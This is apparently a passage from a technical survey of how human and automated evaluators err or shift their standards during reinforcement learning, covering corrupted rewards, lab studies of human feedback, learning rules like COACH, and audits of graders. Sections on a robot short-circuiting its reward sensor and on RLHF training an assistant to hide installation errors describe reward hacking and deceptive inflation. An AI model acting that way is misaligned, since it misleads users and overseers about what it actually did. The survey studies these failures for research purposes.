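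None of these bounds helps much with persistent errors. *C* includes changes to the rewards of actions the learner does not take. If a test suite always passes one faulty program, it adds 1 to *C* on every trial, so *C* equals *T*. A bound proportional to *C* then allows the learner to fail on every trial.

### When the true reward cannot be learned

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses persistent errors. Its agent moves between states, each of which has a true reward and an observed reward between 0 and 1. The two rewards differ in corrupt states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

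If any pattern of corruption is possible, the robot cannot learn what to do. Every world has a mirror world in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes to match, so the robot observes the same rewards in both. Over *t* steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to *t*, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other. For example, if the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, the reward for cakes may be the false one. Everitt and colleagues conclude that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

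Everitt and colleagues prove that limiting the number of corrupt states does not solve the problem, even in easy environments where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and where high rewards are common. An agent that maximises observed reward can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. An agent that allows for corruption and tries to maximise the true reward can do just as badly, because it settles on the state whose observed reward looks most promising, and in some environments that state is corrupt.

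One solution is for the agent to learn about a state while it is in a different one. In the shower, the robot's only evidence about the shower comes from the faulty sensor, but in the kitchen it could ask a person. If at most *q* viewpoints are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward from any viewpoint it knows to be safe, or from a majority vote of more than 2*q* viewpoints, so three are enough when one is corrupt. The vote works only if the uncorrupted viewpoints outnumber the corrupt ones, so it would not correct the error of three judge models that all favour long answers.

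Another approach is to optimise less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of seeking the state with the highest observed reward. If a share *s* of states is corrupt, the agent's average regret in an easy environment is at most 1 − (1 − √*s*)². This bound is about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt, but 0.53 when 10% are. The protection comes from having many more good states than corrupt ones to pick from. Choosing actions at random does not give the same protection, because most actions might lead to a corrupt state.

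### Separating mistakes from aims

A human evaluator's verdicts reflect both what they want and the mistakes they make in judging it. Suppose a reviewer always approves the longer of two answers. The reviewer may value length and judge it well, prefer short answers but consistently pick the wrong one, or have no preference and choose out of habit. All three explanations predict the same verdict on every pair, so collecting more verdicts cannot show which is correct. But a model should write long answers if the first explanation is correct and short ones if the second is.

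*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So even a perfect record of someone's behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

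Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, does not work for inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds only a few instructions to a computer program, so the opposite account of a person's wants is about as simple as the right one. Some absurd accounts are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing or wants to do exactly what they do. A realistic description of human biases is much longer. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any chosen explanation short.

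Solving this problem requires assumptions that the behaviour itself cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an early attempt to learn the planner from supervised examples, which assumes that people are close to rational apart from random slips. Similarly, the line search in the previous section tested its teacher on points where the right direction was already known. The Bradley–Terry formula also makes such an assumption, because it always leads to the first explanation of why the reviewer approves long answers.

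### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator with clear aims and sound reasoning can still reward the wrong behaviour if they cannot see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If no message appears, the user cannot tell whether the assistant did not try to install anything or hid a failure.

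An example with invented numbers illustrates what training does in this situation. A working installation is worth 3 to the user, a failed one −5, and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success produces a confirmation message. When there is no message, the user thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so the user values the result at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

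| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the user judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | −1 |
| Tries, and shows any error | −1 | −1 |
| Tries, and hides any error | −1 | +1 |

Training on the user's judgements favours trying and hiding the errors, although the user would be better off if the assistant did nothing.

Lang and colleagues prove that, when a given outcome always looks the same to the evaluator, RLHF maximises how good the behaviour looks given the evaluator's beliefs. If the resulting policy is not optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes its results look better than they are, as the assistant does by hiding errors. In overjustification, it performs worse in order to make a better impression, for example by cluttering the screen with detailed logs.

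The problem disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it. That evaluator would realise that, after training, a missing message always means a failure, and would value a missing message at −5. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic and suggest that developers instead model what the evaluator believes and correct for it, which improved performance in small experiments.

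Even when developers know the evaluator's beliefs, they may not be able to infer the true values from the feedback. A judgement of −1 for a missing message is consistent with a value of 0 for doing nothing and −5 for a hidden failure, but also with −2 for doing nothing and 3 for a hidden failure. Other comparisons resolve this ambiguity in some settings, but Lang and colleagues show that in others enough remains to allow arbitrarily high regret.

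### Standards that switch

A user who slowly learns to distrust missing messages is changing their standard while the assistant trains. People's standards also change for other reasons, as the laboratory studies in the next section show. Early theorists of learning automata modelled such changes as switches between fixed environments. According to Narendra and Thathachar, Tsetlin, who introduced learning automata in 1961, studied an environment that jumps at random between several sets of penalty probabilities, where the chance of each jump depends only on the current set.

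Suppose that under one standard the teacher penalises the first answer 20% of the time and the second 70%, and that the other standard reverses these figures. If the teacher switches every few trials, the student effectively faces the averages. With equal time under each standard, both answers are penalised 45% of the time, so neither is better. If the first standard applies three-quarters of the time, the averages are 32.5% and 57.5%, and the student does best to stay with the first answer. When switches are rare, the student does better to change its answer when the standard changes.

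Reward-inaction, the rule that ignores criticism, cannot reliably relearn when the evaluator reverses its standard. With the evaluator from the previous section, which accepts the good answer 80% of the time and the bad one 30%, and a step of 0.1, the student on the average path is 99.9% likely to give the good answer after about 138 trials. If the evaluator then reverses its standard, the student keeps giving the old answer, and the evaluator still accepts it 30% of the time. Each acceptance cuts the probability of the other answer by a tenth, so that probability shrinks by an average of 3% per trial. Its sum over all future trials is 0.001/0.03, so the student has at most about a 3% chance of ever giving the newly correct answer again.

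Symmetric reward-penalty adapts quickly because it never settles on one answer. With the same evaluator and step, the probability of the first answer moves on average 9% of the way towards its long-run level on each trial. The reversal changes that level from 0.78 to 0.22, and on the average path the student favours the new answer within eight trials. Because it never settles, the student also gives the correct answer only 78% of the time even when the standard stays the same.

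Narendra and Thathachar mention two ways to make a rule like reward-inaction more flexible. The designer can reset all the probabilities to equal values at regular intervals, or stop any probability from reaching 0 or 1. Under the second method, a student that must give each answer at least 1% of the time will eventually detect a change in the standard. If the standard varies on a known cycle, as when a teacher is stricter every afternoon, the designer can use a separate automaton for each part of the cycle, so that each one faces a stationary teacher.

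Some changes in standards don't require a more flexible rule. In *Learning Behaviors of Stochastic Automata and Some Applications* (Baba, 1983), a student learns from the average score of several teachers, who each give a score between 0 and 1 and may change their standards over time. Baba proves that a suitable rule is ε-optimal if one answer's expected penalty, averaged over the teachers, stays below every other answer's by a fixed margin on every trial.

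Individual teachers may even reverse their views. Suppose two teachers penalise the good answer 10% of the time and the bad one 90%, while a third switches to penalising the good answer 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. The average rates are then about 33% for the good answer and 67% for the bad one, so the good answer is still penalised less. The proof does not cover changes that make a different answer the least penalised on average.

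*A Solution to the Stochastic Point Location Problem in Metalevel Nonstationary Environments* (Oommen, Kim and colleagues, 2008) presents the first known method for finding a point on a line when the point moves at random and the advice about it is unreliable. Like Oommen's earlier method, it divides the line into steps and moves the guess along them. If 70% of hints are correct, a guess that takes one step per hint moves towards the target by an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 steps per hint, so it falls behind a target that moves faster than that. Larger steps allow it to follow a faster target but make the estimate coarser. The search by Raghunath and colleagues, which permanently discards parts of the line, would lose a target that moved into a discarded part.

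### How much of the past to keep

Bandit learners usually estimate each action's average reward from past verdicts, so to adapt to a changing evaluator they must decide how many old verdicts to use. A sliding-window learner averages only the last *W* verdicts on each action. A longer window reduces sampling error but includes older verdicts given under a different standard.

If the evaluator accepts an answer about half the time, an average over a window of its last *W* verdicts has a sampling error of about 0.5/√*W*. If its acceptance rate also drifts steadily by δ per verdict, the average lags behind the current rate by about δ*W*/2, because the verdicts in the window are on average about *W*/2 verdicts old. The sum of the two errors is smallest when *W* = (0.5/δ)^(2/3). For a drift of δ = 0.001, or one percentage point every ten verdicts, the best window is about 63 verdicts.

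| Window, *W* | Sampling error | Lag error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.005 | 0.163 |
| 63 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.095 |
| 250 | 0.032 | 0.125 | 0.157 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.500 | 0.516 |

Even with the best window, the total error is nearly 0.1. That is small enough to rank two answers reliably if their acceptance rates differ by 0.5, but not if they differ by 0.1. More verdicts would help only if they arrived faster than the standard changed. If the drift were a hundred times slower, the best window would be about 1,360 verdicts and the total error about 0.02.

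A discounted learner keeps every verdict but gives older ones less weight. If it multiplies the weight of all earlier verdicts by about 0.97 each time a new one arrives, its sampling error and lag are the same as for a window of 63 verdicts. After a sudden reversal, the window drops the last of the old verdicts once 63 new ones have arrived, while the discounted average still gives the old ones a small weight.

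Both methods also require the learner to keep trying answers it currently rates as bad, because it receives verdicts only on the answers it gives. Learners that track their own uncertainty do this automatically. As old evidence about an answer drops out or loses weight, their uncertainty about it grows, and they eventually try it again.

A variation-budget bandit limits only the total change in average rewards over the whole run, *V*, which may come as one large jump or many small shifts. Spread evenly over *T* trials, this budget gives a drift of *V*/*T* per trial. With the best window, the error per trial is proportional to the cube root of the drift, so the total error over the run grows as *V*^(1/3) · *T*^(2/3). Analyses of these bandits find the same growth rate for regret. The average regret per trial therefore shrinks towards zero if *V* stays fixed as the run gets longer, but if the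 standard keeps moving at the same speed, *V* grows in proportion to *T*, and so does the total regret.

### When the learner causes the change

In all of these models, either the standard moves independently of the learner's improvement or the guarantee limits how far it can move. The problem is harder when the learner's own behaviour changes the standard. Baba describes work by Srikantakumar and Narendra in which an answer becomes more likely to be penalised the more often the student gives it. The application was telephone routing, where a line becomes busier as more calls use it.

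Suppose a teacher tires of repetition, so that the penalty probability is 0.2 + 0.6*p*₁ for the first answer and 0.4 + 0.6*p*₂ for the second, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the student gives each answer. If the student always gives the first answer, the penalty probabilities are 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Under reward-inaction, the student's probabilities stop changing on average when the two penalty probabilities are equal, which happens when the student gives the first answer two-thirds of the time. Neither answer is best on its own, so the student has no single correct answer to become certain of.

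If the teacher instead grows to like what they often see, the result can depend on luck. Let the penalty probabilities be 0.6 − 0.4*p*₁ and 0.5 − 0.4*p*₂. A student that starts from even odds is criticised less for the second answer and tends to move towards it. But if a few lucky verdicts raise the probability of the first answer above 62.5%, that answer is criticised less, and the student tends to move towards it instead. Both outcomes sustain themselves. A student that always gives the first answer is penalised with probability 0.2, and one that always gives the second is penalised with probability 0.1.

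Several of the earlier guarantees fail here. The results for reward-inaction rely on a constant difference between the two acceptance rates, but in this example the difference changes sign as the student learns. Baba's condition fails because neither answer has the higher acceptance rate throughout. The best window depends on how fast the standard drifts, but a learner that uses a shorter window changes its behaviour faster and can speed up the drift.

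Some regret bounds still hold when an adversary reacts to the learner's past choices. However, they compare the learner with other actions using the rewards from the actual run, and a different learner would have met a different standard. The student that always gives the first answer is penalised with probability 0.2, and would be penalised with probability 0.5 if it switched to the second answer for one trial. Its regret is therefore zero, even though a student that had always given the second answer would be penalised with probability only 0.1.

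## Laboratory studies of people giving feedback

The theory so far assumes that an evaluator judges each action and may err or change standards. In the laboratory, people who train simulated animals and robots also use rewards to encourage the learner and to hint at its next move. Many reward the same action differently once the learner has improved, even though they have made no mistake and still want the same result.

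### Encouragement and hints

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie learned by Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Participants could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about that object. The instructions described these messages as feedback and said that participants could not tell Sophie what to do. All but one participant taught Sophie the task.

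Many participants used the rewards to give instructions anyway. Fifteen of them rewarded the empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to use it. But the algorithm treated every reward as feedback on the last action. If Sophie had just put down the flour by mistake, the algorithm would count a hint about the bowl as praise for the mistake. Such hints act as systematic false positives because they depend on which useful object is nearby, not on the quality of the last action.

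Participants also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8% on average), and most of them already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said in interviews that they expected the robot to learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have stopped giving criticism because Sophie did not visibly react to it. This bias towards praise need not reduce J, but it makes a learner that ignores criticism more likely to get stuck on a bad action.

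Thomaz and colleagues found that the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although they had expected people to give less feedback as the novelty wore off. Many participants ended up giving about one reward for every action. Participants said they gave more once they realised their feedback was working. This is poor timing for Q-learning, which benefits most from early rewards.

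### Standards that rise with the learner

Animal trainers often reward rough attempts at first and demand more later. They might praise a dog for approaching a hoop, then only for putting its head through, and finally only for jumping through it. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, concluded from this practice and from earlier work on software agents that human reward is a moving target, because trainers raise their standards as performance improves. They designed a learning method around this idea but did not test the idea itself.

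MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking on green ones. After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, and +50, for praise and treats. A setting of 0 meant doing nothing.

The experimenters had programmed all the dog's moves in advance. In the first two walks, some participants saw a bad dog that went straight through the green squares, some saw a middling dog that took a detour around them, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest safe route. The experimenters also told participants beforehand which kind of dog they had. In the third walk, every dog took the detour, so all participants judged the same first step.

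| Dog's behaviour in the first two walks | Mean feedback on the same step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Middling | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The step drew praise if it was an improvement and criticism if it was not. Trainers differed a good deal, as the standard deviations show. The bad-dog group differed significantly from the other two, but those two did not differ significantly from each other, so the difference between −18.3 and −10.8 may be due to chance.

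These trainers were not stationary evaluators, because they were judging the dog's progress, which depends on what the dog did before. A dog that learned would therefore get praise for the detour at first and criticism for it later, even though nobody misjudged the dog or changed their mind about the best route. The learner's own improvement causes the drift, as in the models at the end of the previous section.

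This can mislead a learner. Suppose the bad, middling and good routes are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the trainer scores each route by how much better it is than the dog's usual one.

| Dog's usual route | Score for the bad route | Score for the middling route | Score for the good route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Middling | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Good | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The good route has the highest score in every row, so the trainer's ranking is correct throughout. But a learner that compares old scores directly with new ones may go back to the middling route, because that route scored +5 early in training and the good route, now routine, scores 0.

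### Praise loops

A learner can also misread feedback by treating praise as something to collect. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues contrast two kinds of learner. One takes each reward to mean that the action it follows was right. The other tries to maximize its total reward over time, as standard reinforcement learning does.

In their first experiment, 39 people helped train a school of 24 virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping in the garden. Each dog took one step, and together the 24 steps covered every possible move. Participants scored each step from −1 to 1. Six of the moves form a circuit that follows the path, cuts back through the garden and returns to the start. The scores for these six moves added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants.

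A dog that tries to maximize its total reward and gives enough weight to future rewards would keep walking this circuit. At the trainers' average scores, ten laps earn 12 points, while entering the house earns at most 1 and ends the walk. The trainers correctly scolded the dog for entering the garden, but their praise for returning to the path and following it outweighed the scolding. To prevent the repeated laps, they would have needed to make the penalties for leaving the path at least as large as the praise earned on each lap.

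Most participants believed that a dog would accept scolding for the sake of later praise. When Ho and colleagues asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, 92% said it would. Yet only one participant gave feedback that suited a reward-collecting learner. Seventeen broadly praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 praised any move that kept the dog on the path, even if it was walking away from the house, so a reward-collecting dog could exploit their feedback by pacing up and down the path.

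In the second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog was programmed to improve until its behaviour was perfect on days six and seven, then to walk the circuit on day eight. By then participants had reduced their praise for correct steps but not stopped it. This made loops less rewarding, but the circuit still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 participants gave it a positive total. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports three further sets of experiments in which people showed the same strong tendency to use feedback as communication.

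Praise loops, in which a learner repeats a cycle of actions to keep earning praise, require an evaluator who scores individual steps. They can't arise when a language model gets one rating for each complete answer, but they might when a model gets separate rewards for the stages of a long task.

### Judgements that widen as faults become rare

An evaluator's standard can also shift because the mix of things to judge has changed, even when the evaluator isn't considering the learner's progress. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while students who saw a constant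 mix did not.

The effect persisted through several attempts to remove it. It appeared in 39 students even though the experimenters had told them in advance how the number of blue dots would change, and in 37 students in a study comparing gradual with sudden decreases. In a study of 91 students, the experimenters asked some to answer consistently and offered others $10 as well if they were among the five most consistent. The instruction alone did not reduce the effect, but adding the money reduced the estimated effect by about 30%. When blue dots instead became more common, students called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

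The last of the seven studies is closest to grading. In it, 84 students played members of an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Bad answers also become rarer when a learner's training succeeds. If the effect carries over, someone screening the learner's answers for bad ones will start to reject borderline answers they used to accept.

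Later work found that the direction of the shift depends on whether people are told if their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed data from 51 people, who each did the task both with and without feedback on every answer. When blue dots became rare, people without feedback called more borderline dots blue, as in the original study, but with feedback they called fewer dots blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they rarely say "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms. A second experiment, with 48 people and rounded or bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had done the task with feedback first did not widen the category when they later did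 it without feedback.

Replications with more realistic material have found weaker effects. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells, whose share fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals did so less. Without feedback, neither group shifted much. They also review three studies of face matching without feedback, of which one found widening, one a small effect and one no effect.

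Reluctance to report rare targets is much better established. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 results, found that this reluctance grows roughly in proportion to the drop in target frequency and that feedback strengthens it. Just knowing that targets are rare can also produce it. An evaluator who has learned to expect good answers may therefore let more bad ones through, the opposite of the error in the ethics study. The laboratory results do not show which tendency would be stronger in a person grading a steadily improving model.

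An automatic grader would not necessarily shift as people do. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare. On a test with few examples of that category, the network recognised only 61% of them and almost never misclassified the common category, so its bias was the opposite of the students'. They also cite studies in which people's judgements of women's body size widened while their judgements of men's did not, and suggest that social expectations may influence the effect.

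### Criteria that change during grading

In most of these experiments, people judged one simple quality. Graders of language-model output usually have several criteria, and they may not know all of them when they begin. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine software practitioners who used a tool that turns a person's criteria and grades into automatic checks. They had up to 40 minutes to assess a model that picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets, and they marked its answers with a thumbs up or down.

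Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad answer they had not anticipated, and they also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to pass answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. They relaxed their standard to suit the model, whereas the dog trainers had become stricter as the dog improved.

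One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer they did not think was bad, in order to match their earlier grades. This made their grades more consistent over time, but the grades no longer reflected what the participant wanted. Insisting on consistency can therefore keep a standard in use after the evaluator has abandoned it.

*Who Validates the Validators?* gives a reason to doubt that the participants' criteria would have settled with more time. The participants adjusted their criteria to the answers they saw, so a new model that answered differently could lead them to adjust again. The study reports interviews and observation and does not measure how many verdicts would have changed.

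In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a larger study, 50 evaluators scored agents in real time on bowling, treasure-hunting and hide-and-seek tasks. They gave very different scores to near-identical stretches of behaviour at different moments. Changing standards could explain this, but so could lapses of attention or slow reactions.

### From short sessions to long training runs

The virtual-dog studies give good evidence about cause because the experimenters fixed the dog's behaviour. When people score an identical step differently, the difference must come from the people and what they have seen. But this also means the feedback never changed what the dog did, so the studies cannot show whether a real learner would have gone wrong, or whether the trainers would have noticed and corrected the mistake.

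The sessions were also short. Each participant in the study by MacGlashan and colleagues watched three walks, and each of the eight "days" in Ho and colleagues' second experiment had at most six steps. These results show that people's standards can change within minutes, but they provide little evidence of how far standards change over months of grading. We also can't convert a shift on a slider into an error rate for judging essays or computer code.

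The form of the feedback also matters. Most of these participants scored one action at a time, whereas people who supply preferences for RLHF usually compare two answers to the same prompt. A rater who has become stricter may think less of both answers and still prefer the same one. But if the criteria change, as they did for the practitioners, a new criterion can reverse the preference.

### Learning from "better than before"

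Designers can also build learners that allow for changes in human feedback. Knox and Stone's method, TAMER, fits a model to the trainer's rewards and always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It does not add up future rewards, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered each action's consequences. The learner therefore gains nothing by walking in circles to collect more praise. Each new reward shifts the prediction for that kind of action towards the new value, so recent feedback counts for more than old feedback.

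TAMER learns quickly. In Tetris, it cleared about 66 lines by its third game, when the best of the unaided methods that Knox and Stone list cleared about 5. However, two of those methods cleared more than 300,000 lines a game after thousands of games.

TAMER can unlearn a behavior when the trainer tapers praise. For example, a robot might have learned from many quick rewards that staying still is worth 5 and moving forward is worth 3. The trainer, satisfied, now gives a single reward of 1 for staying still. TAMER lowers its estimate of what staying still is worth, and if the estimate falls below 3, the robot moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues consistently produced this kind of unlearning on a real robot.

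Their alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as a judgement of how an action compares with the learner's current behaviour. Reinforcement learning calls this quantity the advantage, *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), where *Q* is the total reward expected after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *V* is the total expected from following the current policy in that situation. GRPO estimates the advantage by subtracting a group's average score from each score in the group, whereas COACH relies on the trainer to make the comparison.

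After each action, COACH changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

α · *f* · ∇π(*s*, *a*)/π(*s*, *a*),

where *f* is the feedback, π(*s*, *a*) is the probability of the action, ∇π is the direction in which θ must move to raise that probability, and α is the step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, however faint the praise, and zero leaves the policy alone. Dividing by π corrects for the fact that the learner tries common actions more often.

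This rule tolerates rising standards because action probabilities always add up to 1. If every action in a situation gets the same score, the resulting changes cancel on average, so lowering all scores equally does not alter the average direction of learning. MacGlashan and colleagues show that when feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH follows the slope of expected reward and converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

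To give exactly this feedback, a trainer would have to know the learner's policy, but in practice trainers estimate it by watching. In Ho and colleagues' second experiment, people's ratings of the dog's ability correlated at 0.93 with its programmed ability, so people may estimate the policy well in a simple task. But the scores they gave differed from the advantage. An action that the learner always takes has an advantage of zero, yet participants gave −18.3 to a dog of middling ability that repeated its usual detour, and they kept praising a fully trained dog for correct steps. People seem to combine a judgement of progress with a fixed idea of the right behaviour.

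MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports. The test therefore shows that COACH can work on a physical robot, but not how it would perform with ordinary users.

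The robot version also keeps a decaying record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, so that praise can reinforce the steps that led up to it. Many tasks discount future rewards, multiplying a reward one step away by a factor γ below 1. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH with such a trace ignores γ. Ignoring γ does no harm if the feedback is the advantage, because later advantages average out to zero. It can produce a worse policy if the trainer bases feedback only on the immediate reward or marks each action right or wrong.

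Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two directions. Going left earns 4 and then 10, and going right earns 10 immediately. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and always goes left. With γ at 0.5, it gets 9 instead of 10.

Shah and colleagues correct this with a variant, E-COACH, that multiplies the feedback at step *t* by γ^*t*. They prove that it converges under any of the three kinds of feedback if the trainer uses that kind consistently. But with face-value rewards, the learner converges towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward. This is the right behaviour only if the rewards define the task correctly. The 17 trainers who praised every step on the path gave rewards of roughly this kind, and a dog that maximised them would walk back and forth outside the house.

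## Audits of how often human and automated evaluators err

The researchers who ran the virtual-dog experiments knew which step was right because they had designed the task. Someone who audits a grader of essays, programs or chatbot answers needs another standard to compare the grader's verdicts with. Every available standard misses some kinds of mistake, so an error rate means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

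### What an audit compares the verdicts with

The most direct way to audit an evaluator is to test it on questions whose correct answers are already known. The auditor compares each verdict with this answer key and counts the false positives and false negatives. This method misses mistakes in the key, which are common. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and in 62% of a sample of database-query problems. They also describe a study that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad labels. Of these, 16.4% were correct, because the key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

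When there is no answer key, auditors often ask a panel of experts. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems that act in the physical world handle risks, had two experts grade responses separately and then settle their disagreements. Judge models graded the same responses. On one part of the benchmark, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each accepted three of the 51 failing responses, a false-positive rate of 5.9%. With so few failing responses, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 16%. Using a panel also leaves any mistakes that the experts share undetected.

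Agreement between experts can look better than it is when nearly all verdicts are the same. In *DelegationBench* (2026), two reviewers checked 200 actions by AI agents. One marked 197 correct and three uncertain, while the other marked 192 correct and eight incorrect. They agreed on 95.5% of the actions, but two people handing out verdicts at random in these proportions would agree on 94.6%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

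κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

The two reviewers agreed little on whether actions were correct, with a κ of only 0.17 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The second reviewer marked eight actions as incorrect, and the first marked none of those eight as incorrect. They had interpreted "correct" differently for actions such as a safer substitute for the expected one, so *DelegationBench* does not use correctness as a measure.

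An auditor can detect some errors without an outside standard by asking an evaluator to judge the same thing twice and checking whether the judgment changes. With judge models that choose between two answers, the auditor can also reverse the order of the answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its choices after such a reversal. If each pair has one better answer, one of every two conflicting choices is wrong, so this judge errs at least 7% of the time across the two orders. The true figure could be much higher, because repeated ratings don't reveal consistent errors, such as when a judge model prefers the same wrong answer in both positions or a person misunderstands a criterion in the same way every time.

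An auditor can also rewrite a correct answer without changing its meaning, for example by turning 1/2 into 0.5. Any evaluator that rejects the new version is provably wrong, and nobody has to grade anything by hand. But the audit covers only the rewrites the auditor thought of, and it does not measure how often a real model would write its answers that way.

### Disagreement that is not error

Many of the questions that evaluators face have no single right answer, so two evaluators can disagree without either being wrong. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

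Before discussion, two researchers comparing a pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time. If one proposal in every pair is better and each researcher independently identifies it with probability *q*, two researchers agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². An agreement rate of 53% then implies that each is right about 62% of the time. The 62% figure is meaningless if many pairs have no better proposal.

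Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to classify the causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
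| Confusing text, or doubt about how far the proposal answers its question | 11% |
| Other | 19% |

Only about a quarter of the disagreements arose because one researcher misread something or lacked knowledge, which a careful second look could correct. Others were about how well a technique will work, which has an answer that the researchers could not yet have known. In others, the researchers weighed importance and novelty differently, and treating one side as mistaken would mean choosing a standard for them.

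Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence. For the final benchmark they also required a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers match 77% of these labels. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure is 83%. Both figures overstate how often experts agree about ordinary proposals, because the filters removed most of the close calls.

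The best model in the August 2026 test, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and nearly all the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Some of the models' errors were systematic. Under the rubric, graders were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal, and one reader of *TASTE* objected that this was too little for a considered opinion.

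### People who contradict themselves

Different values may explain why people disagree with each other, but not why one person gives the same thing two different scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of scores that the same person gave to very similar items. They used two collections of human ratings: PRISM, which covers chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

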